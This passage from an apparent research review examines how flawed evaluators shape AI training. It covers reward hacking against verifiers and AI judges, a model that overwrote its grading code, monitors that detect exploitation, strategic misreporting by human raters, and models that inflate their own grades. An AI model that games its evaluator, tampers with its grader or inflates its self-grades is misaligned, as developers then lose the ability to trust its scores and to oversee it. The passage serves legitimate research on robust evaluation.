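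Across the experiments, the verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of training results. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong numbers that the verifier accepted, so that it passed only near misses on one side of the right answer. This verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the trained models did worse, probably because the errors now pushed their estimates in one direction. The effect of a flaw also depends on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so the flaw involving that word had no effect on it. But the same model collapsed with most versions of the near-miss verifier, which had caused only a plateau in the untuned models.

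The main pattern held across three random seeds, three training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but all of the evidence comes from one arithmetic task with artificial flaws.

### AI judges in training

AI judges have flaws like this even when nobody adds them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu, who trained a model on competition maths with an AI judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts. In 5 of 10 runs the model collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into giving empty answers that the judge approved. The runs differed only in their random seed, so a developer who trained once had an even chance of seeing nothing wrong. In another experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a model's outputs became the same stock opening phrase.

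Li and colleagues then retrained the judge on the kinds of output that had fooled it. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judges prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. But another search for weaknesses found new outputs that the retrained judges wrongly passed 9% to 31% of the time. The experiment used only one pairing of model and judge.

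Gupta and Joshi report that several central results in this field rest on a single seed or a single pairing of model and judge, and that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. This could matter a lot, because models differ in how readily they exploit an evaluator. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating, and then trained them in a setting where cheating was rewarded. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps. Llama-3.1-8B cheated little or not at all.

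With a natural judge, it is hard to tell when exploitation begins because nobody knows the true quality of the answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias. They trained Qwen3-4B on an AI judge's rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular output format. They used each feature with two kinds of task, instruction following and medical questions, which gave eight settings.

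The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight cases, starting between step 68 (blessings in medical answers) and step 478 (self-praise in instruction following). It never exploited blessings in instruction following or the special format in medical answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in those tasks for the model to discover in the time available.

The starting points differed in their odds ratio over the first 60 steps, which is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a bad one does. Where the ratio was between 0.91 and 1.09, exploitation began by step 116. Where it was between 0.53 and 0.86, exploitation took 301 to 478 steps. As in the arithmetic experiments, training spread a feature sooner when it already accompanied good work. The evidence is only six data points from one small model.

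Once the model discovered an exploit, its use usually grew fast. The exception was the special format, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time even when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Varying the bonus between 0.3 and 1.0 hardly changed the speed of growth, though a larger bonus sped up the learning that led to discovery. Exploitation also hurt real performance. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

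### Leaky tests and narrow checks

Software tests also pass wrong answers, but the consequences can be mild. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained one group of small models on 250 short Python tasks with their original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs through. A second group trained on the same tasks with about 105 tests per task. Zhang fixed the main predictions in advance and ran five seeds per group for 400 steps.

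The leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points compared with the stronger tests. On held-out tasks, the models trained with leaky tests were 0.20 points worse, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse. So the extra reward did not reflect extra skill, but the leaky tests did little measurable harm. Both groups gained only about two points on these tasks during training, so a loss near 0.74 points would be about a third of the gain.

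About 15% of rewarded programs failed the stronger tests at both the start and the end of training. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, and on the task with the most confirmed wrong programs, all 55 of them were different. A program that wrongly passes one task's tests doesn't help with the next task, so the model had no general trick to learn. Gupta and Joshi report that the share still hadn't grown after 800 steps. Zhang found a flat or falling share in three model families, two of them not Qwen, but none of the models had more than 1.5 billion parameters.

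Developers can find leaky tests before training with little compute. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the stronger ones. This failure rate predicted which tasks would produce wrong rewards (a rank correlation of 0.80). According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removes about half of the wrong rewards. At this scale, though, repair mainly makes the training reward more accurate and does little to improve the model's skill. The stronger tests also make mistakes. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that these tests rejected in the main experiment and found that only 48% were wrong.

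The outcome is worse when one shortcut works on many tasks. Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles in which the model had to find a general rule that explained some labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the labels were correct, so trained models learned to list the labels one by one, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. Training reward and true reward began to diverge at about step 250. Helff and colleagues fixed this with a structural check, which also tested whether a solution still worked on an equivalent version of the puzzle. A list of labels fails this test, and the gap between the two rewards stayed near zero when the check was used.

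Some models can change the evaluator itself. In an experiment by Wu and Tang that Gupta and Joshi report, Phi-4-mini could overwrite the code that graded its programs. It did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. Wu and Tang found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with taking shortcuts, and reduced the advantage of attempts that showed it strongly. Overwriting fell to 24.9% and the solve rate rose to 12.0%. This helped, but putting the grading code out of the model's reach is a better remedy when possible.

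### Which way evaluators err

Evaluators that match answers against a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based maths verifiers and found that more than 99% of the answers they passed were correct. But the verifiers passed only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. On general science questions, one of them passed 47%. The verifiers reject more correct answers as models get stronger, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are longer and can be written in more ways.

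AI judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi compared two evaluators on the same maths problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, while an AI judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. However, one maths reward model passed only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Software tests tend to pass too many wrong solutions, but when a language model wrote the tests, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected a known correct solution. An evaluator's errors therefore depend more on what it checks and who built it than on its broad type.

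The direction of the error matters because a model can usually learn to avoid wrong rejections. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that rejected every answer in English. Its false-negative rate began near 100%, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums, so the errors only delayed its learning. If the model can't avoid the wrong rejections, for example because they cover a whole subject, the training just fails to teach that subject. Wrong acceptances can do more harm because they can train the model to stop giving correct answers altogether.

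Replacing a rule-based checker with an AI judge may remove errors that mostly slow training and add errors that the model can exploit. Huang and colleagues combined the two by consulting a small AI judge only when the rules rejected an answer. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 55.0% with rules alone to 57.3%, but training took about 26% longer. The model can still exploit the judge's errors, since any wrong answer the judge accepts earns the full reward.

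### Why accuracy before training predicts little

Developers usually choose an evaluator by measuring its accuracy on a fixed set of answers. This works for ruling out poor evaluators. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the trained model worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But accuracy can be misleading when choosing among evaluators that are already fairly accurate.

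Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their small judge to make it more accurate. On answers that the rules had rejected, the share of correct answers it recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its approvals that were correct rose from 68% to 73%. But the model trained with the fine-tuned judge did worse, averaging 55.6% against 57.3% for the model trained with the original judge. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while accuracy, as measured by a stronger model, fell. The model had learned to submit meaningless text that the judge approved.

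The original judge was also easy to fool in direct tests, yet the model never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model was too weak to find the judge's flaws, in which case a more capable one might. A judge trained to answer yes or no immediately, without written reasoning, resisted nearly all their attacks, and in training its reward stayed within 0.004 of the stronger model's assessment. They propose that written reasoning gives misleading text more chances to influence the verdict. The training evidence comes from a single judge and a Qwen policy.

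Evaluation also gets harder as the trained model improves. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to 4,444 problems without an answer key. Stronger models made mistakes that were harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers caught fell from 68% for the weakest answering models to 17% for the strongest. Judges also rejected more correct answers on hard problems. The study compared different models rather than one model over time, so it shows how drift could happen in training but doesn't measure it.

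In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured wrongly awarded credit during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with rubrics, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they asked three frontier models to check the rubric criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

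| Domain and training judge | Wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong judge | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

On the medical questions, the weak judge had looked tolerable beforehand, agreeing with the three frontier models on 83% of criteria. During training with that judge, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. The pattern was the same for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The judges mostly erred by crediting a criterion when the answer met only part of it, merely implied the point, or only touched on the right topic. The mix of mistakes was much the same for both judges and throughout training, but the weak judge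 made about seven times as many.

Using a stronger judge didn't solve the problem, because the rubric can also be at fault. Gupta and Joshi found that judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, even when the other model had been trained with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the training gains were mostly in completeness, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness got worse. The rubrics rewarded answers for including things and did little to penalise errors or padding.

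### Bringing in a trusted evaluator

If a developer can't trust an inexpensive evaluator throughout training, they can use a better one some of the time. Egashira and colleagues alternated their flawed verifiers with a perfect one. For the flaws that caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. Countering the collapse required using it on every second step. At one step in ten, the model still collapsed, only slightly more slowly.

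In most cases the model still kept using the trigger, and learned to combine it with correct answers. The flawed verifier then passed every answer, so the model learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier. This works well when the trigger is harmless, such as an extra word. When the trigger interferes with solving the problem, each step with the flawed verifier undoes part of what the model learned from the perfect one. Using a trusted evaluator on half of all steps also gives up much of the savings from using a cheap one.

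A better evaluator costs less when it is used only for monitoring. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a procedure in which the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family score the same answers every 20 steps, using questions from outside the training domain. A growing gap between their scores is a sign that the model is exploiting the training judge.

A developer without a stronger judge can still look for signs that the model is exploiting its evaluator. In the experiments with injected biases, Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the training logs without telling it about the bias. The agent detected the exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of the step where it started were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which looked at each step separately, missed three of the six. Mahmoud and colleagues compared how likely the trained model was to write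 its rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. In all four runs, the gap between the two likelihoods stopped closing within 100 steps of peak quality, so it could help a developer decide when to stop training.

Monitoring of this kind depends on the better evaluator being hard to fool. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which training against judges that reason before scoring produced answers that also fooled the stronger reference judge. The trained model reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark. When both judges accept the same bad answers, the gap between their scores stays small and doesn't reveal the errors.

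## Why would human evaluators misreport, and how far can they move a model?

Human raters can gain from misreporting if it helps someone they care about or pulls the model toward their own preferences. Economists have studied the wish to help in workplace appraisals, using theory and experiments. Research on raters who try to steer a model is newer and consists mostly of proofs.

### Leniency toward the person being rated

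Kusterer and Sliwka (2023), in *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, use a model that builds on one by the economists Prendergast and Topel from 1996. A supervisor sees $n$ samples of a worker's output, with an average score of $\bar s$, and knows that workers in general average $m$. The supervisor's best estimate of the worker's performance lies between the two. The weight on the samples is

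$$w = \frac{n\sigma_a^2}{n\sigma_a^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of performance between workers and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the error in one sample.

Adding a point to the rating is worth $\eta(\beta+b)$ to the supervisor. Here $\eta$ is the supervisor's concern for the worker, $\beta$ is the bonus the worker earns per rating point, and $b$ is the pleasure the worker takes in a higher rating. The further the rating rises above the best estimate, the more the next point costs the supervisor. The rate $c$ at which this cost grows combines the supervisor's own wish to be accurate with any pay for accuracy. The supervisor stops where gain and cost are equal, and reports

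$$r = \underbrace{(1-w)\,m + w\,\bar s}_{\text{best estimate}} + \underbrace{\frac{\eta\,(\beta+b)}{c}}_{\text{leniency}}$$

If $b$ is negligible, doubling the bonus doubles the leniency. Doubling the weight on accuracy halves it. The leniency term doesn't depend on how well the worker performed, so all of a supervisor's ratings shift up by the same amount.

Suppose performance averages 40 with a standard deviation of 15, and the error in one sample also has a standard deviation of 15, so that $w = 0.5$. A worker whose sample score is 60 has an estimated performance of 50. If every supervisor adds 10 points, the report is 60, and an employer who knows this can subtract 10 to recover the estimate. But if some supervisors add nothing and others add 20, a report of 60 could come from an estimate of 60 or 40.

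Kusterer and Sliwka's formula for the share of the variation in performance that ratings can predict simplifies to

$$R^2 = w\cdot\frac{w\sigma_a^2}{w\sigma_a^2+\sigma_L^2}$$

where $\sigma_L$ is the standard deviation of leniency between supervisors. Average leniency doesn't appear in it. With the numbers above, the formula gives:

| Leniency | One sample | Four samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% |
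| 10 points from every supervisor | 50% | 80% |
| 10 points on average, standard deviation 5 | 41% | 70% |
| 10 points on average, standard deviation 10 | 26% | 51% |

The same problem arises when developers fit a reward model to scores from many raters. But if one rater scores all the answers to a prompt, or picks the better of two, that rater's constant leniency cancels out.

### What happened when ratings set pay

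Kusterer and Sliwka tested the model on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They had 780 workers type out text from 100 hard-to-read images under time limits. Other people acted as supervisors, each rating one anonymous worker from 0 to 100%. Supervisors saw the worker's results on either one or four of the ten pages of images, plus the distribution of all workers' scores.

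In some treatments, each rating point earned the worker two cents. The experimenters paid this bonus, so generosity cost the supervisor nothing. In some treatments the supervisor also lost money for inaccuracy, about 4 cents for a rating that was 10 points off and $1 for one that was 50 points off. The six treatments had 130 pairs each:

| Pages seen | Rating sets worker's bonus | Supervisor paid for accuracy | Average performance | Average rating | Variation in performance that ratings predict |
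|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | 42.6 | 43.2 | 18.0% |
| 1 | No | Yes | 42.4 | 42.6 | 12.0% |
| 1 | Yes | No | 42.8 | 51.5 | 7.5% |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 42.4 | 46.7 | 13.4% |
| 4 | Yes | No | 42.7 | 50.4 | 16.8% |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 42.3 | 45.6 | 26.4% |

When no money depended on the rating, supervisors were accurate on average. The bonus raised ratings by 8.3 points, or about a fifth. Accuracy pay removed roughly two thirds of this effect, although a supervisor who added 10 points gave up only 4 cents and earned the worker 20 cents. Without a bonus, accuracy pay had no significant effect on the average rating, because there was little leniency to remove.

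The evidence on lost information is weaker. Each row of the last column describes one sample of 130 pairs, and in Kusterer and Sliwka's test, the bonus's harm to an employer's promotion decisions was significant only at the 10% level. The model's explanation, that the loss comes from differences in leniency, doesn't fit well either. Those differences should spread the ratings out, but the variance of the ratings was 638 without the bonus and 633 with it. Instead, the ratings followed performance less closely. The benefit of seeing more pages is clearer. With four pages, ratings responded more strongly to what the supervisor saw, and the squared error fell significantly.

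The model also predicts that supervisors who care more about others will be more lenient, especially when a bonus is at stake. Kusterer and Sliwka measured this concern by having supervisors divide money between themselves and a random worker. Without a bonus or accuracy pay, supervisors who were one standard deviation more generous in this task gave ratings 5.6 points higher. The bonus did not widen that gap, and accuracy pay removed it.

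Across all six treatments, the generous supervisors were also more accurate. Their squared error was 65 lower, compared with 543 in the treatment with no incentives. They spent about 13 seconds longer on a rating that otherwise took about 90, and wrote longer explanations. Kusterer and Sliwka think this extra care outweighed the leniency. They did not design the experiment to test that, and they did not assign generosity to supervisors, so something that goes along with generosity could be the real cause. They also expect fondness for a particular worker to make ratings worse.

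### From appraisals to model outputs

Ratings in real firms show both leniency and compression. *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems* (Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange, 2017) studied a Scandinavian service company with a five-point rating scale, where about 91% of ratings were a 3 or a 4. Moving to a supervisor who was one standard deviation more generous raised a worker's rating by 32%.

Frederiksen and colleagues conclude that part of this difference reflects real managerial ability, since the teams of generous raters also did better on objective measures and those raters earned more themselves. Raters in AI training don't manage the model, so that explanation doesn't apply to them. But subtracting each rater's average could still remove real differences in quality, because a rater who happens to receive better answers should give higher scores. Before subtracting, a developer has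 to assign answers to raters at random or have several raters score the same ones.

The leniency motive probably matters less when evaluators rate model outputs than when they rate people. A model earns no bonus, so $\beta$ is zero, and in the experiment ratings without a bonus were accurate on average. The motive applies again when a person is responsible for the output, for example when a reviewer approves reference answers that a colleague wrote for pay, or when employees score their own team's model. Fear of the other person's reaction can add to it. When Kusterer and Sliwka later let workers divide money with their supervisors, the workers rewarded high ratings and punished low ones.

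### Exaggerating to move an average

A rater may misreport to influence the model, even without caring about anyone being rated. Suppose a developer asks three raters how cautious a model should be, from 0 to 10, and uses the average. Their true preferences are 2, 4 and 9, so honest reports give 5. The rater who wants 9 does better by reporting 10, and the one who wants 2 does better by reporting 0. The third can then bring the average to 4 by reporting 2. All three reports are now false, and no rater can gain by changing their own.

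Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, prove that, in general, if everyone wants a different result, then in every equilibrium all players except at most one report the most extreme value allowed. If one player does report something in between, the average lands exactly on that player's target. Players can reach an equilibrium without knowing what the others want, by taking turns adjusting their reports in response to the others' latest ones.

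If the median replaced the average, the raters who want 2, 4 and 9 would get 4 by reporting honestly. The one who wants 9 is already above the median, so a higher report wouldn't change it. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves that no individual can manipulate the median, or any other fixed quantile, when each quantity is settled separately.

Another drawback of the median is that it gives no extra weight to more accurate raters. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) shows that the resulting loss persists however many rounds of labels the developer collects, even if all raters are truthful. Medians of related scores can also be inconsistent. Suppose an overall score must equal accuracy plus style, and three raters give accuracy and style scores of (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0), with overall scores of 4, 4 and 0. The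 median accuracy and style scores are both 0, but the median overall score is 4. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* proves that, for most sets of connected questions, no rule can be immune to manipulation, always consistent, and neutral between raters and between opposite answers.

### One rater against ten

Raters in RLHF usually compare answers instead of reporting a number, and they want a certain kind of model. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyse this case in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each of $k$ raters labels $n$ pairs of answers that the developer chose in advance. A rater's satisfaction with an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and the weights differ between raters. An honest rater picks the answer that is better by their own weights with the logistic probability used in reward models. A strategic rater chooses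 false weights and labels every pair as a person with those weights would.

Each rater's utility is their true satisfaction with the trained model's answers, with no money involved, and the developer wants to maximise average satisfaction. A training method is strategyproof if labelling honestly serves each rater at least as well as labelling by any false weights, whatever the other raters do.

Kleine Buening and colleagues first show that two published methods fail this test. One estimates the weight each rater gives to each feature of an answer, then trains the model to maximise the raters' total satisfaction. Suppose there are two features, and answer A has 0.5 of each while answer B has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. Rater 1 cares only about the first feature and rater 2 only about the second, each with a weight of 1. With honest labels, A wins because its total satisfaction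 is 1 and B's is 0.75, and rater 1's satisfaction is 0.5. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, with a weight of −1, A's reported total drops to 0.5 and B wins. Rater 1's true satisfaction rises to 0.75, and rater 2's falls to 0.

The same lie also works against the other method, which maximises the satisfaction of the least satisfied rater. If rater 2 gives both features equal weights of 0.5, honest labels lead to A, which gives each rater 0.5. After rater 1 lies, A appears worthless to rater 1, so the method chooses B.

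Kleine Buening and colleagues then build a case in which a single rater does far more damage, by exaggerating a feature that nobody cares about. Their construction works for any number of raters. With eleven, ten of them mildly like the main feature of answer A. Rater 11 likes a feature that answer B has only a trace of. But B is also full of a third feature, such as bullet points, which matters to no one. Rater 11 claims to love bullet points:

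| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True satisfaction of each of the ten raters | 0.099 | 0 |
| True satisfaction of rater 11 | 0 | 0.100 |
| True total | 0.990 | 0.100 |
| Satisfaction that rater 11's labels imply | 0 | 0.995 |
| Total the method sees | 0.990 | 0.995 |

The method chooses B, and the raters' total satisfaction falls by 90%. Making the trace smaller can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 100%, and B remains rater 11's best possible outcome.

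This case depends on rater 11 reporting a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's. A developer could rescale every rater's weights to the same length, and A would then win easily. But rescaling discards real differences in how much people care, and it doesn't stop the two-rater lie, where B would still win 0.53 to 0.50.

### The price of ruling out lies

Kleine Buening and colleagues next prove that any strategyproof method must have a very bad worst case. With $k$ raters, it can achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best possible total satisfaction, even with unlimited labels. The proof turns training into an election:

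1. Take any election with $k$ voters and a list of candidates. Turn each candidate into an answer with a feature of its own, so that raters can value each answer independently.
2. Give each rater a satisfaction of 1 for their favourite answer, almost 1 for their second choice, and almost 0 for everything else.
3. Run the training method and declare its chosen answer the winner. If no rater can gain by lying to the method, no voter can gain by lying in this election.
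4. Apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. It shows that a voting rule with no gain from lying either always elects one particular voter's favourite or never chooses among more than two candidates.

Both kinds of rule can fail badly. Suppose a method always follows the first of ten raters. Rater 1 likes answer A best and answer B almost as much, while the other nine like B best and A least. The method chooses A, which gives a total satisfaction of about 1, when B would give nearly 10. A method that can only choose between two answers does even worse when all ten raters want something else.

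Using a lottery doesn't help. A random rule with no gain from lying must be a mixture of these two kinds, by a later theorem of Gibbard's. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite but share the same compromise as a close second. Following a randomly drawn rater gives them a total value of about 1, while the compromise would give nearly 10. If there are enough other answers, a rule limited to two answers will almost never include the compromise.

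The bound covers methods that have to work for every possible combination of preferences and answers. It doesn't predict how much a typical group of raters would lose.

### The median method and its assumptions

To escape the bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. They assume that the model can raise or lower each feature independently of all the others. The best model for a given set of weights then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one, so only the signs matter. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

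1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's labels, using the weights that make the labels most likely (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE).
2. Draw a confidence region around each estimate, to allow for the limited number of labels.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters. Do this for every combination of weights within the confidence regions.
4. Choose the model whose satisfaction score is best in the worst of those cases.

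If the developer could read each rater's chosen weights directly, a rater could never do better by lying. A rater who wants more of a feature already counts on the positive side, so claiming a larger weight can't change the sign of the median. Claiming a negative weight can only push the median away from what the rater wants. The two-rater lie worked because choosing B meant giving up the second feature to get more of the first, a trade the model doesn't have to make when the features are independent.

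In practice the developer has to estimate the weights from noisy labels, and a lie can sometimes pay. With $d$ features, the gain is at most

$$\text{constant}\cdot\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Four times as many labels per rater roughly halve this limit. The factor $\kappa_i$ is smaller when rater $i$'s comparisons cover every kind of model the training could produce. Ordinary guarantees require good coverage only of the best model, but a lie might lead to any of them.

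With $k$ raters who each give $n$ labels, the method's shortfall from the best model is of order $\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring logarithmic and coverage factors. Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second, so with ten times as many raters, each one needs about a hundred times as many labels to keep the second term the same.

The first term also depends on the median being close to the average when there are many raters. That holds if preferences are symmetric around their average, but not in general. Suppose 60% of raters mildly dislike a feature (−0.1) and 40% strongly want it (+1). The average weight is +0.34 but the median is −0.1, however many raters there are, so the method would remove a feature that increases total satisfaction.

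The assumption that features are independent is a strong one for text as well. A model can't add detail to an answer without making it longer, so a rater who wants short answers could gain by pretending to dislike detail. Kleine Buening and colleagues support the method with proofs but don't show how it performs in training a language model.

### Exaggeration in pooled labels

Most developers pool all the labels and fit one reward model, without estimating separate weights for each rater. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes how this can amount to a Borda count, a voting rule in which an answer earns a point for every answer a voter ranks below it. Voters can manipulate a Borda count by putting a strong rival to their preferred answer in last place.

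For example, three raters rank four answers. Two rank B first and A second, and the other ranks A first and B second. All three put C third and D last. B wins by 8 points to 7. If the rater who prefers A moves B to the bottom, A wins by 7 points to 6. This rater has falsely labeled C and D as better than B.

Raters can also gain by exaggerating how strong their preferences are, without giving any false rankings. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that in pooled training a rater always gains by reporting stronger preferences than they have, and always gains more by exaggerating more. They assume that preferences are weighted sums of features, each rater provides a fixed share of the labels on every comparison, and the comparisons match the ones the model faces later.

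Raters who give labels can exaggerate by choosing the answer they prefer more often than their real preferences would lead them to. A rater who likes A one point more than B would honestly choose A 73% of the time. If the rater labels as though that preference were three times as strong, this rises to 95%. If the rater provides a tenth of the labels on that pair, the exaggeration raises A's share of all the labels by only 2.2 percentage points, and choosing A every time would raise it by only 2.7.

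So one rater among many has little influence if the model reproduces the pooled shares. But training usually pushes the model beyond those shares, towards the higher-scoring answer. Suppose the pooled share for A rises from 49.0% to 51.2%, and a reward model reproduces these shares exactly. A's reward advantage then changes from −0.04 to +0.05. Under the KL formula for fully optimised training, with a penalty weight of 0.01, a model that started out undecided would choose A 99% of the time instead of 2%. A single rater therefore matters most when the others are evenly split and the KL penalty is small.

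Raters who always choose the answer they prefer can't exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training is then strategyproof, provided the model reproduces the vote shares. The Borda example doesn't contradict this, because in that example the answer with the most points wins outright. But asking raters for a firm choice hides how much they care, so a large group with a weak preference can override a small group with a strong one.

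Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this loss has no upper limit in the worst case, then estimate it on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving car dilemmas and language model answers (2,387 raters). The researchers compared the best possible outcome with a strategyproof rule that follows a randomly chosen person. The rule lost only a limited share of the total benefit, because none of the datasets had the pattern behind the worst case. These estimates come from fitted preferences, so they show how much benefit strategyproof training would lose but not how often people lie.

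### Evidence on paid raters

There is little evidence of deliberate misreporting in AI training, and none of the studies discussed here documents a paid rater who mislabelled answers to steer a model. The closest evidence comes from Kusterer and Sliwka's online supervisors, who raised their ratings by 8 points when someone else's pay depended on those ratings. But they were rating typing and had no model to influence.

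There is much more evidence of poor or unstable labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who banned a small number of raters for "very poor quality data". That phrase describes the labels, not the raters' motives. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites agreement rates of 76% among raters whom OpenAI had screened and 63% among Anthropic's raters. Two people choosing between two answers at random would agree half the time. With so much ordinary disagreement, a strategic rater would be hard to spot.

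Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels don't express a stable preference. In two RLHF datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency biased the results instead of averaging out. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

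Raters may not notice when a label isn't theirs. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between two texts, and 91% of the swaps went undetected. Wu also found that when half of a reward model's training labels were corrupted, picking the answers it scored highest was no better than picking at random, although its scores kept rising.

Working conditions could also shift labels without raters intending it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that raters under sustained psychological strain come to prefer different answers. Averaging would not remove a shift that many raters share, so it would enter the reward model. The paper offers a mathematical model and an audit plan, but testing whether strain causes the shift would require data on individual raters or controlled experiments.

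Carelessness falls between honest error and steering. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats effort as a choice that the company can't observe. A careless rater misreports to save time and doesn't care what the model learns. Payments and test questions can target this carelessness when the right answer is known, but they are less useful against a rater who answers the test questions honestly and lies only on matters of opinion.

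The two behaviours should also differ in consistency. Careless raters tend to contradict themselves when they see the same pair twice, while a rater who exaggerates in the way Wojtowicz and colleagues describe is more consistent than an honest one. A filter that removes inconsistent raters would therefore keep the exaggerators and give them a larger share of the labels.

Researchers could test this directly by borrowing Kusterer and Sliwka's design. They could give two random groups of raters the same pairs of answers on a contested topic, and tell only one group that its labels would shape a widely used model. If that group's choices were more one-sided than the other group's, the difference would measure how much raters change their reports to gain influence.

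## Do AI evaluators misreport when their grades have consequences?

Researchers can run this kind of test more easily on AI evaluators than on people. They can have the same model grade the same kind of answer when nothing depends on the grade and again when something does. If the model overrates answers in both cases, it has a trained-in bias. If it overrates them by more when the grade matters, the extra amount is misreporting. Removing the consequences would stop the misreporting but leave the bias in place.

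### Models that set their own reward

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, made this comparison during training. Wireheading means gaining reward by controlling how it is measured instead of by doing the task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: labelling film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. Code scored the summaries by how much their wording overlapped with a reference summary. Each task had three versions:

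| Version | Model grades its own answer | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score |
| Honest | Yes | External score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

In the Selfgrade version, giving full marks earns more than grading accurately unless all the model's answers deserve full marks. Let 1 be the highest possible grade and $r_{\text{task}}$ the most that accurate grades can average. Africa and Ting prove that giving full marks is worth at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ more than grading accurately. Grading accurately now brings no future benefit to offset the loss, because the model can give full marks to every later answer either way. If accurate grades average at most 0.2, giving full marks gains at least 0.8 each time.

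A model that grades its own answers can learn to inflate the grades without reasoning that this raises its reward, because a slightly generous grade already brings an above-average reward and so becomes more likely. The update also reinforces the graded answer, whether or not it was good. Once every grade is full marks, the rewards no longer differ and learning stops.

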